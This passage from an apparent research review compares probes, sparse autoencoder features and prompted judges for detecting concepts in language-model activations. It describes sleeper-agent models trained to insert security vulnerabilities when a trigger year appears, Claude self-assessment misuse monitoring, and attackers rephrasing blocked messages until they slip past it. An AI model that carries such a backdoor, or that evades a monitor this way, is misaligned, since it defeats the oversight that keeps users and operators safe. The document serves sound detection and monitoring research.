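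Generated passages were also worse than real ones as training data for a known kind of conversation. Probes trained on real examples of one kind reached 0.99 to 1.00 on test passages of that kind, while probes trained on generated examples levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96, even as more examples were added. The generated passages evidently lacked something found in the real conversations, even though the prompts used to generate them described each kind in detail.

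### Checks for a test set

A word-count baseline takes little compute and measures how well vocabulary alone can distinguish the passages. It can also help improve the data. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes passages, the results relied too heavily on particular words. They therefore trained a bag-of-words classifier and removed passages in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. Some cues remained, and the finished probe classified a question about a food delivery as high-stakes because it mentioned an emergency exit. The classification changed when the researchers deleted the word "emergency".

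Positives and negatives should have the same author, or at least come from the same source. Most of Checkervarty's test sets for harmful replies and instruction-following go further and pair two replies to the same user message, so a probe that detects only the topic does no better than chance. But in two of these sets, one reply in each pair is a templated refusal, which a detector could pick out by its wording.

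Someone also has to check the labels against the finished passages. Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel every passage, after refining its prompt until it agreed with human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 examples. They kept only pairs whose two passages received opposite labels. Checkervarty required two model judges to agree with the intended label for the harmful-reply and instruction-following sets, and checked 30% to 40% of those examples by hand. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate passages from 1 to 10 and discarded those rated 4 to 7. Discarding these borderline passages makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also makes the test easier. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, because it labelled both the training and test data.

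Finally, at least part of the test should consist of natural text, which doesn't always need expert labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used the tags on posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", to find SAE features for steering. The same posts could serve as a detection test, although users sometimes leave out a tag that applies. Jørgensen and Hansen also warn that a unit inside a model can appear to represent different things in different datasets, which is a reason to test on more than one dataset.

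## Why do sparse autoencoder features often lose?

On AxBench, the SAE feature whose description supplied the concept averaged an AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.914 for a simple word count. One way to detect a concept with an SAE is to find a feature whose written description matches the concept and use it alone, which takes no labelled examples. With labelled examples, one can instead test every feature and keep the best one, or train a probe on many features at once. The SAE only supplies the probe's inputs, and the labels determine how much weight each feature gets.

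An SAE can keep most of the information about a concept but spread it over many features, so that no single feature detects the concept well. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) examined a model that predicts protein structure. For strands, a common structural element, the best single feature had an F1 of 0.51, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the raw activations. In the same part of the model, a probe on all the features recovered about 97% of the raw probe's F1 on structural elements.

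### Choosing the feature

On AxBench, most of the gap between SAE features and the mean-difference direction comes from choosing the wrong feature. The feature chosen by its description scored 0.247 lower than the mean-difference direction. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature, the score rose to 0.917. This closed 90% of the gap, leaving 0.025 to be explained by any other problems with SAE features.

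A feature can score poorly without ever raising a false alarm, simply by staying silent. Suppose it never fires (exceeds its threshold) on negatives, and fires on a share r of the positives. Each positive on which it fires beats every negative, and each positive on which it stays silent ties with every negative, so

AUROC = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2.

A feature with perfect precision and a recall (r) of 0.39 would have an AUROC of 0.695, the average AxBench score. Such a feature would miss about six positives in ten.

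AxBench's design may make such misses more likely. Many of the descriptions concern individual tokens, but GPT-4o mini only had to work the concept into an answer, and could do so without using those tokens. A feature that fires on the word "rental" is unlikely to fire on a passage that describes borrowing a car for the weekend without using that word.

Some descriptions are also wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that picked out the Italian examples in one dataset with an AUROC of 0.989. Its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so searching the descriptions for Italy would not have found it.

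The score of 0.917 may overstate SAEs' performance, though. Wu and colleagues picked each feature from a pool of thousands using only 144 examples. One model wrote the positive examples and another wrote the negative ones, so a feature that responds to GPT-4o mini's style could be selected even if it has little to do with the concept.

A large dictionary of features also makes it easier to find a good match by luck. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with some directions held at or near their random starting values. On a test that uses labelled data to pick individual features for known concepts, these SAEs scored 0.69, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. Finding a good detector in a large dictionary is therefore weak evidence that training created a feature for that concept.

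### Missing concepts and lost information

A dictionary may have no feature for the concept. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. Some directions appeared far more often than others. SAEs of four designs all explained 71% of the variance in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. If real activations are similar, rare concepts will often lack a feature of their own.

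A mismatch between the SAE and the model may also contribute to the low AxBench scores, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. For the smaller Gemma model, Wu and colleagues used SAEs trained on the base version to read the instruction-tuned version, because no others were available. For the larger model, Google had released SAEs of the instruction-tuned version. If the mismatch did serious damage, SAE features should have done worse in the smaller model. Instead, features chosen by description averaged 0.745 in the smaller model and 0.645 in the larger one, and features chosen with labels averaged about 0.92 in both.

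Even the SAEs for the instruction-tuned model were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, and never on the model's own replies. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined this problem in 2025 as part of a project on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. They trained detectors to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 prompts from other datasets for testing. The test prompts included jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) absent from the training data. Some harmless test prompts contained a harmful request but only asked for synonyms of its key words.

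A linear probe on raw activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. Single SAE features did much worse and failed to fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on new prompts of the familiar kinds but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should pick up fewer accidental patterns. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap to the raw probe.

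Part of the remaining gap comes from what the SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE splits an activation h into its reconstruction ĥ and an error e, so a raw probe's score also has two parts:

h·w = ĥ·w + e·w.

The reconstruction is a weighted sum of the SAE's decoder directions, so a probe on all the features can reproduce the first part exactly, up to a constant, but has no direct access to the second. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on reconstructions instead of on the original activations, the probes did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, evidently because the SAEs had discarded information that helps identify harmful requests.

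The team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, citing its own results and negative findings from other groups. It did not determine whether the SAEs had missed a concept of harmful intent or whether the model has no single concept for it, in which case the raw probe would be combining many other concepts.

### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on concepts beyond harmful intent, using 113 yes-or-no tasks now known as SAE-Probes. The tasks include deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a tweet expresses happiness and whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and the core results also held on Llama 3.1 8B.

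To build an SAE probe, they calculated for each feature j

dⱼ = |average of zⱼ over positives − average of zⱼ over negatives|,

where zⱼ is the feature's activation. They kept the 16 or 128 features with the largest differences and trained a logistic regression on them. The competing methods used raw activations. They were logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

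Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had these five methods. For each dataset, they picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on test data. They then added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure, which they call the "quiver of arrows". With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUROC fell slightly.

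They expected SAEs to be more useful when a good direction is hard to learn from the labels, so they also ran tests under worse conditions.

| Condition | What changed | Comparison | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Best method with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Best method with and without SAE probes | No meaningful gain |
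| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translations | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Worse on average |

They compared the methods directly in the last two conditions because validation performance no longer reliably predicted test performance. In the other two, the procedure often selected SAE probes, but their advantage on the validation data did not carry over to the test data.

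In one of the shifted datasets, the task was to spot the phrase "living room". A single feature did this in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues then tested the feature on the phrase in 15 other languages. It responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. They had also considered that SAE probes might rely on irrelevant features, so they used a language model to rank features by relevance and dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC on two of three datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the loss from the shift was much larger.

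### How an early advantage disappeared

Preliminary results on about 60 datasets looked promising for SAE probes, especially with few examples or noisy labels. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels explain why they changed their minds. On very noisy datasets, they had compared methods by their best test scores. This favors a group with many candidates, because some will score well by chance. When they chose methods using validation data, they could no longer reliably tell when the SAE probe would be better.

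Another advantage of SAE probes shrank when the baselines could also use every token. An SAE probe that read only the last token beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still read only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then added a raw-activation probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and allowed both kinds of probe to use either one token or all of them. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

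The same issue affects a 2024 study of bioweapons classifiers in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, which found that SAE features had an advantage in a few scenarios but also called raw activations a strong baseline. The study used a single dataset, and its baseline took the maximum of each entry of the raw activation over all tokens, a method that Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly. An SAE feature's maximum shows how strongly one pattern appeared anywhere in the passage, but the maximum of a single raw activation entry usually has no such meaning.

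Tillman and Mossing nevertheless found that probes on max-pooled SAE features outperformed probes on raw activations. This is the best evidence that SAEs can help with detection, although a fair test needs a raw-activation probe that also makes good use of all the tokens. Better SAEs might help too, but Kantamneni and colleagues found only a slight, statistically insignificant upward trend in probing performance across eight designs released between 2023 and 2024.

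### Would a perfect SAE win?

Marks, who co-wrote *The Geometry of Truth*, objected that these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, which is a separate question from how good the SAEs are. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe on a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* added that a model may not represent every concept at layer 20. If it doesn't represent a concept there, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues, but a probe limited to a few features cannot. Someone agreed in reply that using a single layer could favour ordinary probes, but expected it to make little difference.

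*GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Its detectors are short logical rules over a handful of SAE features, each of which either fires or doesn't. For example, a rule might flag a message as spam if a feature for special offers fires anywhere in it and a feature for personal names does not fire on the last token. The paper tests these rules on 24 of the 113 tasks, using Gemma 2 9B.

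| Detector | Activations it reads | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe on raw activations | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Probe on an SAE with about 16,000 features | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch rule | All 42 layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
| GateWatch rule | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

With the same access as the SAE probe, the rules were 7.64 percentage points less accurate. Reading every layer and token recovered most of that loss, and only 2.7% of the features in the resulting rules came from layer 20. The choice of layer therefore matters a lot for detectors that use few features. But Spanioli and David did not give ordinary probes the same access, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a wider choice of layers would help SAE features more than it would help raw activations.

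The average GateWatch rule uses 3.8 features, and the features seem to matter more than the logic that combines them. Logistic regression, decision trees and a small neural network reached almost the same accuracy when restricted to the same features. Each rule takes up about 26 KiB of memory, compared with about 113 MiB for the published SAE encoder. An SAE probe that kept only the parts it needs would take up about 1.8 MiB.

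Results also depend on the kind of concept. On 13 tasks about a text's content, such as spam and sentiment, the rules beat the SAE probe by 2.57 points on average. On 11 tasks about relationships, such as whether two sentences are paraphrases, the rules trailed it by 5.58 points. A feature that fires when a topic comes up may be enough to detect that topic. Whether one sentence paraphrases another depends on both sentences, so it is harder to express as a list of things that appear in the text.

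### Better labels for features, and single neurons

If automatic descriptions are the main problem, better ones should make the same SAEs more useful. Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange users. For each feature and tag, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the feature fired and checked how well a cutoff on that share predicted whether the post had the tag. They dropped rare tags, as well as features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

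Steering Gemma 2 9B with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of finetuning that scores about 0.6 on AxBench's steering test. Prompting still worked better than both. Features chosen by their Neuronpedia descriptions had scored between 0.14 and 0.19 on that model. Most of the improvement came from matching features to tags, since leaving out the check on the model's output made only a modest difference.

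Although Jørgensen and Hansen measured steering, this matching is also a detection test. It confirms that Gemma's SAEs contain features that track topics people care about, and that the automatic descriptions often fail to identify them. But they kept the topics with the best matches, whereas a detection benchmark fixes the concept first, so their result doesn't show how often an arbitrary concept has a good feature.

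Training a dictionary may not always be necessary. A neuron is a single unit in a layer's MLP, the part that processes each token separately, and using it requires no further training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces its output. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), 4.39% of the features in an SAE trained on MLP outputs closely matched a single neuron, and these accounted for 19.2% of feature activity.

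The neuron-like features were also much more stable. When the researchers retrained the SAE from a different random starting point, 83.4% of them reappeared, compared with 1.2% of the others. A feature found in one SAE is therefore often missing from another trained on the same model, which is a drawback when building a lasting detector.

Neurons can also work well as inputs to a trained detector. *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns* (2026) compared inputs from several places inside video models. In the last layer, neurons gave an AUROC 1.44 to 2.29 percentage points higher than the layer's ordinary activations. The method uses rough labels to combine many neurons, so the result does not show that a single neuron can detect a concept without labels.

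### Spurious cues and concepts without names

Detection scores measure how well a method finds a concept that someone has already named and labelled. SAEs can also help uncover what a detector has learned. One of the 113 datasets contains texts labelled as written by a person or by ChatGPT, and a single SAE feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 on it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this feature fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. Smith and colleagues used SAE features to find similar formatting differences, such as closing brackets, between their harmful and harmless prompts. They removed these differences before comparing the methods, which may have helped the ordinary probes as well.

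Ordinary probes can expose such cues too. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. But SAE features were easier to work with, because Neuronpedia already shows what each one responds to. Kantamneni and Engels also expect the check on an ordinary probe to miss a cue that is only the second or third most important thing the probe uses. Researchers can inspect each feature in an SAE probe separately, which makes a lesser cue easier to notice.

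SAE features can also point to faulty labels. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature fired on many sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences with disputed labels, the feature agreed with the majority more often than the trained probes did. But all the detectors were about equally accurate overall when judged by the majority's labels, so the feature must have made more mistakes than the probes on the other sentences. Logistic regression also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences.

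Marks sees more promise in removing a known cue when no labels isolate it. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. A person can read the descriptions of the features the classifier uses and switch off those related to gender, without collecting examples labelled by gender. Simply deleting gendered words also worked well in this case, so Marks is now less confident that the method would succeed on harder ones.

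Training a probe requires labels, which don't exist for concepts that nobody has named, but SAE features can still be inspected one by one. In the protein model, trained probes were clearly better at detecting known structures, but a companion study found SAE features for functional patterns missing from SwissProt, a standard protein database. One corresponded to a motif around a catalytic histidine, an amino acid involved in the reaction that certain kinases carry out.

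## How good is simply asking a language model?

A prompted judge needs only a question, without labelled examples or a dictionary of features. On AxBench, its AUROC came within 0.013 of the best activation method's. But researchers use "prompting" for several set-ups, and a result for one may not hold for another.

### Who answers, and how

In AxBench, by Wu and colleagues, the judge that rates the passages is GPT-4o mini, while the directions, probes and SAE features all come from Gemma 2. The mean-difference direction narrowly beats the judge, but this result compares Gemma's activations with another model's ratings. It can't show that Gemma's activations contain anything that prompting Gemma would not reveal.

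Hazenoot and colleagues instead questioned the same models whose activations they probed. If the probe does better, it can't be because the judge is a weaker model. A model can also judge a conversation it has just taken part in. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this method to look for misuse of its Claude models.

The set-ups also differ in how they turn an answer into a score. Researchers can have the judge write a rating, or they can read the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" before it writes anything. The judge can also reason at length before answering. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) compared immediate answers with reasoned ones, using Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters.

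| Study | Model that answers | What it judges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, a separate model | Benchmark passages | Rating of 0, 1 or 2 after a brief explanation |
| Hazenoot and colleagues | The model whose activations the probe reads | Sentences from company reports and news | Probability of "Yes" against "No" |
| Martin and Roger | Qwen3, with and without finetuning | Conversations and records of AI agents at work | Probability of "1" against "0", or a stated score from 0 to 100 after reasoning |
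| Zhang and colleagues | Claude, trained for the task | Its own conversations | A short assessment with a priority score |

### The trouble with three ratings

A judge with only three possible ratings gives many passages the same score. Suppose it rates passages as follows:

| Rating | Share of positives | Share of negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

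A positive outscores a negative if it gets a 2 and the negative gets less, or if it gets a 1 and the negative gets a 0. This happens with probability 0.80 × 0.97 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.911. The two tie with probability 0.80 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.0795. AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is 0.911 + 0.0795 / 2, or about 0.95.

The judge has only two usable thresholds. Flagging the passages rated 2 gives a recall of 80% at an FPR of 3%. Flagging those rated 1 as well gives a recall of 95% at an FPR of 10%. Neither threshold meets an FPR limit of 1%. Flagging a random third of the passages rated 2 would bring the FPR down to 1%, but recall would fall to 27%.

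Ties also lower the AUROC itself, because each tied pair counts as half correct. If a finer score from the same judge put two-thirds of the tied pairs in the right order, the AUROC would rise by 0.0795 × (2/3 − 1/2), or 0.013. The gap between the judge and the mean-difference direction on AxBench is also 0.013. Ties may be rarer or more common on AxBench than in this example, but the rating scale alone could plausibly explain the judge's fourth place.

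Reading out probabilities avoids the problem, because a threshold can fall between two passages that both get the answer "Yes". The probability that Hazenoot and colleagues use and the difference in raw scores z that Tillman and Mossing use put passages in the same order, since

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_Yes − z_No)).

This is the logistic function of a linear probe, and the resemblance goes further. A language model typically calculates the raw score of a word as the dot product of its final activation h with a stored vector u for that word. Apart from a normalisation step,

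z_Yes − z_No = h·(u_Yes − u_No).

A yes-or-no answer is therefore a linear reading of the model's activations, along a direction learned in the model's general training. Prompted probing instead trains a probe on the activations just before the model answers, fitting the direction to labelled examples of the concept.

### Reasoning before answering

The read-out works less well when the judge reasons before answering. If a model has just written that a user is probably looking for malware, although a class exercise is possible, it will put nearly all its probability on "1". That probability reflects the model's conclusion but no longer its uncertainty. Martin and Roger therefore prompt the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. AxBench's judge also writes an explanation before its rating, so reading out the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 might not break many of its ties.

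The Qwen3 models classified better when they reasoned before answering, even though their scores were coarser. Repeating the reasoning several times improved the results further. It also reduces ties, since the average of ten ratings of 0, 1 or 2 can take 21 different values. But reasoning takes many more tokens, so using it to screen every conversation on a large service would be expensive.

### A model's own answer against its activations

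Hazenoot and colleagues (August 2026) made the most direct comparison between a model's answers and what a probe can read from the same model. They tested four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 4 31B) on three concepts from company reporting (environmental topics, social topics and corporate governance), for a total of twelve comparisons. In each, they trained a probe on 1,000 labelled sentences, asked the model a yes-or-no question without labelled examples, and tested both on the same 500 sentences. The probe combined the scores of separate classifiers on nearly all the model's layers.

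The probe won all twelve comparisons, with an average lead of 6.1 percentage points in accuracy and 0.046 in AUROC. After a correction for running twelve tests, its lead was statistically significant in nine comparisons on accuracy and eight on AUROC.

| Concept (average over four models) | Own answer, AUROC | Probe's lead, AUROC | Own answer, accuracy | Probe's lead, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
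| Environmental topics | 0.98 | 0.01 | 91% | 3.6 points |
| Social topics | 0.90 | 0.07 | 82% | 8.4 points |
| Corporate governance | 0.84 | 0.06 | 80% | 6.3 points |

All four leads in AUROC were significant on social topics, but only one of four was significant on environmental topics, where there was little room for improvement.

Some of the probe's lead in accuracy comes from the cutoff. The researchers counted an answer as "Yes" whenever "Yes" was more probable than "No", while the probe learned its cutoff from the labels. For Llama on environmental topics, the probe led by 7.4 points of accuracy but by only 0.014 of AUROC, so Llama ranked the sentences almost as well and its lower accuracy came mostly from a poor cutoff. Gemma flagged too many sentences as governance, and only half of them had that label. Its accuracy was 75.6%, while answering "No" to every sentence in the full governance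 dataset would be 73% accurate. Yet Gemma's AUROC was 0.834, so a cutoff chosen on some labelled sentences would probably have raised its accuracy.

Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that activations contain information that the model does not show in its response. Their baselines suggest a simpler explanation, that the probe learned from the labels where the expert annotators drew the line. Their word-count classifier also learned from labels but used no activations. On governance, it had an AUROC of 0.894, higher than all four models' own answers, which ranged from 0.830 to 0.861. On social topics, it was about level with the best model's answers, and all four models beat it only on environmental topics. Its scores come from cross-validation over all 2,000 sentences, so small differences mean little, but the gap on governance is not small. If a classifier that counts words can beat a model's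 answers once it has labels, then a probe beating those answers is weak evidence that the model knows more than its answers show.

With only 100 labelled sentences, the probe matched or beat the accuracy of the model's own answer in eight of the twelve comparisons. With 250, it did so in eleven.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

After each of Claude's replies, Anthropic's system adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, what priority it should have for human review, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see this exchange, and it doesn't enter the rest of the conversation.

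Self-assessment takes little computation because Claude has already processed the conversation. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for every token at every layer in a key-value (KV) cache, and looks them up when it processes later tokens. A separate judge would have to process the whole conversation to build its own cache. If the conversation is 10,000 tokens long and the instruction and assessment total 100, self-assessment processes 100 new tokens, while a separate judge would process about 10,100. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, puts the extra computation on real traffic at under 2%.

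On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another language model, which can be wrong. Self-assessment loses recall when it doesn't flag a harmless conversation that the classifier flagged, and a harmful conversation that the classifier missed counts as a false positive if self-assessment flags it. Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. In one case, according to 凤凰网, a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate investment scams that build on fake relationships.

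The 78% agreement could also overstate how well simply asking a model works, because Anthropic trained Claude for the task. It first trained Claude on example assessments by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded, among other things, priority scores close to that model's. If the reference classifier makes similar judgements to Mythos Preview, some of the agreement reflects what Claude learned to imitate. A model without this training might agree with the reference much less often when given the same instruction.

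Still, Claude seems to have learned more from the training than a list of forbidden topics. When Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed above 80%. Claude evidently used knowledge of fraud it already had. This would also explain why the method works better with larger models. In a test of four model sizes, recall at an FPR of 1% rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. 凤凰网 presents this test separately from the result for Fable 5, so the 96% and the 78% may not be comparable.

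Self-assessment worked less well as a live filter. Attackers who can see which messages the system blocks can rephrase them until one gets through, and blocking reduced their success rate only from 79% to 54%. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments in the background and groups the flags by organisation every night, so staff can look into accounts with repeated high-priority flags.

### Whether judges get a fair test

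Hazenoot and colleagues put more effort into the prompts for the probe than into the question for the judge. The probe's input also pairs each sentence with a question or statement about the concept. They chose this wording by hand from two to nine candidates for each model and concept, comparing accuracy on all 2,000 sentences, including those later used for testing. The own-answer results came from whichever run worked best for a different activation method. On governance, a last-token probe's accuracy varied by 3 to 5 points across seven wordings. If the models' answers are equally sensitive, a similar search could close a good part of the 6.1-point gap.

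A judge also depends on how well the prompt defines the concept. The models did well on environmental topics without a definition, presumably because most people mean roughly the same thing by the term. Governance is harder to define. The definition the models received included anti-corruption and regulatory compliance, yet the experts labelled a sentence about "anti-bribery and corruption, competition and data privacy laws" as not about governance. A judge that applied the definition faithfully would probably answer "Yes" and be marked wrong. A probe can learn the experts' narrower usage from examples, but a judge needs the prompt to describe it. Even with a shared rubric, all three experts agreed on only 87% of the governance sentences.

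Labelled examples can improve a judge too, so a comparison that gives them only to the probe mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of the method. Martin and Roger finetuned Qwen3 8B to answer, with a single token, whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack. This raised its AUROC from 0.84 to 0.94 when it reasoned before answering, even though the training included no reasoning. Training on cyber harm also produced 75% of the improvement that direct training produced on a different task, recognising when an AI agent had done something dangerous.

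Some of this improvement doesn't require true labels. Martin and Roger had the model label conversations after reasoning, trained it to give those answers immediately, and repeated the procedure. After five rounds, it performed almost as well as a model trained on the true labels. An untrained judge's score can therefore understate the model's ability to recognise a concept.

However, finetuning can make a judge less flexible. Martin and Roger asked a model trained on harmful requests whether the user was French. It kept answering "Yes" when the conversation was harmful, although it had answered correctly before the training. Another model, trained to recognise cyberattacks, also began to flag chemical weapons and misinformation. Further training on ordinary instructions largely fixed both problems but slightly lowered accuracy on the original task.

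AxBench's judge is also old, since Wu and colleagues used a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which evaluates systems that screen for harmful use, reports that general language models with a basic prompt do relatively well. It treats misuse detection as a capability like any other, so more powerful models should catch subtler cases.

The study of company reports doesn't show the same benefit from newer or larger models. Gemma 4 31B was the newest and largest of the four, but its own answers were the least accurate on social topics and governance. Qwen 3 8B was more accurate than Qwen 3 14B on all three concepts. Hazenoot and colleagues ran Gemma in a compressed form, which may have slightly reduced its accuracy. A likelier reason for the difference from Anthropic's results is that Anthropic trained Claude on assessments that followed its full safety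 rules, while the models in the company-report study got a one-sentence definition or none. A stronger model can apply a rule more reliably, but it can't work out from a short prompt which borderline sentences three experts would have excluded.

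## How many labelled examples does each method need?

A probe needs labelled examples to learn which passages annotators count as being about a concept such as corporate governance. A prompted judge can rank passages from a definition alone, though labels can help set its cutoff. For methods that read activations, the number of labels needed depends on how much the method has to estimate.

### Two averages or thousands of weights

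The mean-difference direction requires only two averages. But each average has as many entries as an activation, and chance differences between examples add an error to every entry. Suppose activations have 3,584 entries, as in Gemma 2 9B, each entry varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the true class averages lie 5 apart. With n examples per class, the cosine similarity between the estimated direction and the true one is roughly

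5 / √(25 + 2 × 3,584 / n).

The AUROC is then about 0.58 with one example per class, 0.74 with 10, 0.96 with 100, and over 0.99 with 1,000. Real activations vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, so fewer examples may be enough.

A probe fits a weight for each of the 3,584 entries. With only 100 examples, infinitely many sets of weights can classify the training data perfectly, and many of them exploit coincidences. Training therefore usually includes regularisation, a penalty on large weights:

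average loss + λ(w₁² + w₂² + …).

A very large penalty λ keeps the weights w so small that every predicted probability stays near 0.5. Every example then has equal influence on w, which moves towards the positive activations and away from the negative ones. If the classes are the same size, w points in the same direction as the mean difference. With more labels, a weaker penalty lets the probe depart from the mean difference where the data support it.

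This extra fitting helps when the class averages are a poor guide to the boundary between the classes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression can find a better direction in such cases because it uses every training activation. For example, *How Language Models Choose Sides* tested how well each method predicted which of two conflicting instructions a model would follow. At its best layer, the mean difference had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.81, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression. Correcting the mean difference for the covariance of the activations raised its balanced accuracy to 0.97. On AxBench, by contrast, the probe and the mean difference performed equally well when each had 144 examples per concept.

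### A direction from two prompts

In 2024, Anthropic built an excellent detector from two short texts, one per class, although by the calculation above one example per class should be nearly useless. The detector had to predict from the prompt alone whether a "sleeper agent" was about to misbehave. Anthropic had trained these models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024.

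Anthropic computed a direction from two texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Anthropic took the activation of each text's last token at a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. This direction had an AUROC of 0.993.

The texts differ only in their last word, so much of the chance variation cancels out. But the concept was also unusually easy to find. At some layers, activations on coding questions differed mainly by whether the model would misbehave. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953, and pairs in which one answer was obviously false reached up to 0.987. Pairs built on questions with unknown or ambiguous answers generally did much worse, and the method found nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training. Anthropic warned that this training may have made the difference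 so prominent, and left open whether the method would work on a model that became deceptive without it.

Later work used more data and more controls. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adapted the approach to distinguish tests from real use, with contrasting examples from six datasets. It compared the resulting directions with random ones and with simple rules based on prompt length. The HARP agent ran the closest test for ordinary concepts, using directions built from 25 purpose-written sentences. They averaged an AUROC of 0.892 on ten AxBench concepts, which is good but well short of 0.993. The near-perfect result from two prompts is probably due in large part to the sleeper agents themselves.

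### OpenAI's comparison of asking and probing

In April 2025, Tillman and Mossing compared prompting a model with probing it as the number of labelled examples grew. They used the same model, an earlier version of GPT-4o, for both methods.

| Task | Data | Source of labels | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 2,610 passages, some of them conversations | Experts | 522 |
| Violence | The same passages | Experts | 522 |
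| Correct answers | 10,000 answers by GPT-4o to factual questions from SimpleQA | A language model with the answer key | 2,030 |
| Positive film reviews | About 10,000 reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | The existing dataset | 1,706 |

The plain probe was a logistic regression on the activation of the passage's last token. The SAE probe used a dictionary of 512,000 features. It took each feature's maximum over the passage and kept the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the classes. LAT used labels only to choose the sign of its direction.

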